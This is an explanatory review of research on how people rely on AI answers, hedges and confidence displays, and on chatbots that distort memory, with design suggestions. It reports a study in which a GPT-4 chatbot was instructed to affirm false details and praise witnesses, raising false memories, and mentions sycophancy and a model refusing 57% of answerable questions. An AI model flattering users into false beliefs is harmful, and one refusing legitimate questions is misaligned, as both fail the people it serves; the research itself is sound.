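A hedge lets a model answer while expressing uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some groups, half the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was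 no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people had lost by using the AI. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges.

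This AI was wrong half the time, which makes any warning look useful. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge on that particular answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, adding the hedge therefore helps on average only when

$$8.4\,(1-p) > 3.0\,p,$$

that is, when $p$ is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges the same calculation gives about 0.57. These cut-offs are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a model that hedges everything would do its users little good. Frequent hedges may also have a wider effect. Participants in the first-person group did better on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% right) than people who never saw hedges (33.0%), perhaps because they had become warier of the AI.

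How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on its exact wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper on how people interpret models' expressions of uncertainty, participants relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% if it began "I would say it's" and 100% if it began "I know it's". In the medical experiment, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Many would have given the same answer unaided, since participants without AI matched its answers 58% of the time.

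### How well users judge reliability

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI's answers. Only 14 respondents said they always checked them. Participants in Nahar's experiment noticed a modest difference, rating right answers 0.82 points higher than made-up ones on a five-point scale.

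In the medical experiment, participants got 33.0% of questions right when the AI gave a wrong answer without hedges, compared with 64.7% on the same questions for people without AI. Over all eight questions, people using the unhedged AI were about 10 percentage points less accurate than people without it, yet they were about equally confident in their final answers (4.30 and 4.22 out of 5).

Showing a confidence figure may not solve this. In interviews with eight users, Warren's team found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as how closely it followed its source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked the answer. The team then showed 5,151 people a single chatbot conversation with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or nothing extra. The confidence displays and sources slightly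 changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

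### When the AI asks the questions

A chatbot can also distort what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four groups of 50. A control group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot.

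Some participants answered questions on a form, and others answered a scripted "police chatbot" that moved on to the next question after each answer. The last group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to approve answers that agreed with the false details and often elaborate on them. When a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, said the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

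The table shows how many of the five false details participants later accepted as true, as a percentage:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Approving chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions alone caused much of the increase in acceptance of false details. The scripted chatbot gave no feedback, yet acceptance in its group was 16 points higher than in the control group. In the approving chatbot's group, it was nearly 10 points higher still. The control group's acceptance also rose over the week, which may be because the memory test, which mentioned the false details, planted some of them.

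Approval alone can't explain the extra 10 points, because the chatbot also repeated the false details and contradicted people who doubted them. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. Zaragoza's team isolated the effect of approval better and warned participants about the false questions. Chan and colleagues did not give this warning, so some of the yes answers may reflect trust in the police chatbot rather than memory.

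On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence in false memories averaged 1.02 with the approving chatbot and 0.48 in the control group. Any false memory scored at least 1, so these averages must include zeros for people who had none. Part of the doubling therefore reflects how many people had false memories rather than how sure they were. A week later, the average was 1.12 with the approving chatbot and 0.79 with the scripted one. Confidence in true memories hardly differed between groups.

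In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. Misleading chatbots produced more false recollections than misleading summaries. PsyPost notes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that the experiment tested only immediate recall of one article with no personal relevance to the participants. The MIT Media Lab also reports an experiment in which AI-generated videos of AI-edited images led to about twice as many false recollections as in the control group.

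### Five witness rules applied to software

Good interviewers let witnesses say "I don't know", and software can let a model do the same. In tests on models, this permission made firmly stated errors much rarer, and Nahar's experiment measured how users react. But it also means that fewer questions get answered. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of those it should have answered. Refusals should therefore be rare and come with a reason.

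Users also need a way to decline to answer, but Marcoccia's participants had one and hardly used it once AI advice was available. Hiding the advice until the user has answered or declined might protect them better. None of the five experiments tested this, and it would slow down everyone who only wanted a quick answer.

An interviewer should also acknowledge an answer without praising it. The closest test of this for software that questions people is the comparison between Chan's two chatbots, which favours the one that just moved on to the next question. An AI taking a witness statement or a medical history can easily follow this rule, but a tutor can't, because students need to know whether they are right. Withholding praise might also help when a user is questioning a model that has invented an answer, but this is only a guess.

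Police should record a witness's confidence before anyone reacts to the choice. Software could likewise save a model's confidence with its first answer and keep showing it after the user objects. Tests give some reason to do this, since Gemma's confidence moved much too far when another model disagreed. However, the first figure may be worthless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's device and found that its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.471).

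Other models do better, but not reliably. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of 15 models had worse Brier scores than a simple baseline, while the best-calibrated ones were slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer. A developer would have to check each model's calibration before showing its confidence to anyone. Even then, users may trust a precise number too much, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns.

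Software could also record the user's own answer and confidence before showing the AI's. But asking for confidence may encourage people to guess, which the researchers suspect happened in Study 2. Unpaid participants without AI declined 17% of Marcoccia's questions in that study, which asked for confidence, and 32% in Study 3, which didn't.

Unlike a witness, a model can be questioned again with no memory of the first attempt. The software counterpart of a blind lineup officer is a fresh conversation that leaves out the user's guess. When Dutta's team tried this on small models, it removed persistent false answers but also discarded users' genuine corrections. Passing on the user's evidence without the user's conclusion might avoid that, if software can separate the two. A simpler option is to rephrase the user's claim as a question, which reduced sycophancy in the AI Security Institute's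 tests.

When a model checks an answer it has already given, it also matters whether the answer appears in the model's message or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user, and were better calibrated when the user presented it. It therefore recommends putting the answer in the user's message, though this may work less well if the user also insists that the answer is right.

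A second opinion requires another call to the model, and it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. These were tests on models, so they don't show what users would do with two conflicting answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, which suggests that a visible disagreement could be a useful warning.

The last rule is to keep the witness's hedge when writing down the answer. Kwon's tests on models support this for software that condenses conversations into stored notes, where lost hedges led to wrong approvals. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports a related failure, in which an agent treated plausible but wrong details in its stored notes as fact. Users respond to hedges too, but the experiments with users tested only hedges in the original answer, not in a copy or summary. Keeping hedges makes summaries longer and may put people off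 using the system. It also preserves unwarranted hedges along with warranted ones, and Sadi's team found hedging a poor guide to accuracy.

When people copy a chatbot's answer, they can leave out its source as well as its hedge. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote about them, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, those who had used AI were worse at remembering which ideas and text were their own, especially if they had used it for only the ideas or only the writing. Participants also tended to overrate their memory. Someone who pastes a chatbot's guess into their notes may later mistake it for something they knew, so the software should include a label showing the source when text is copied, though the experiment didn't test whether this would help.
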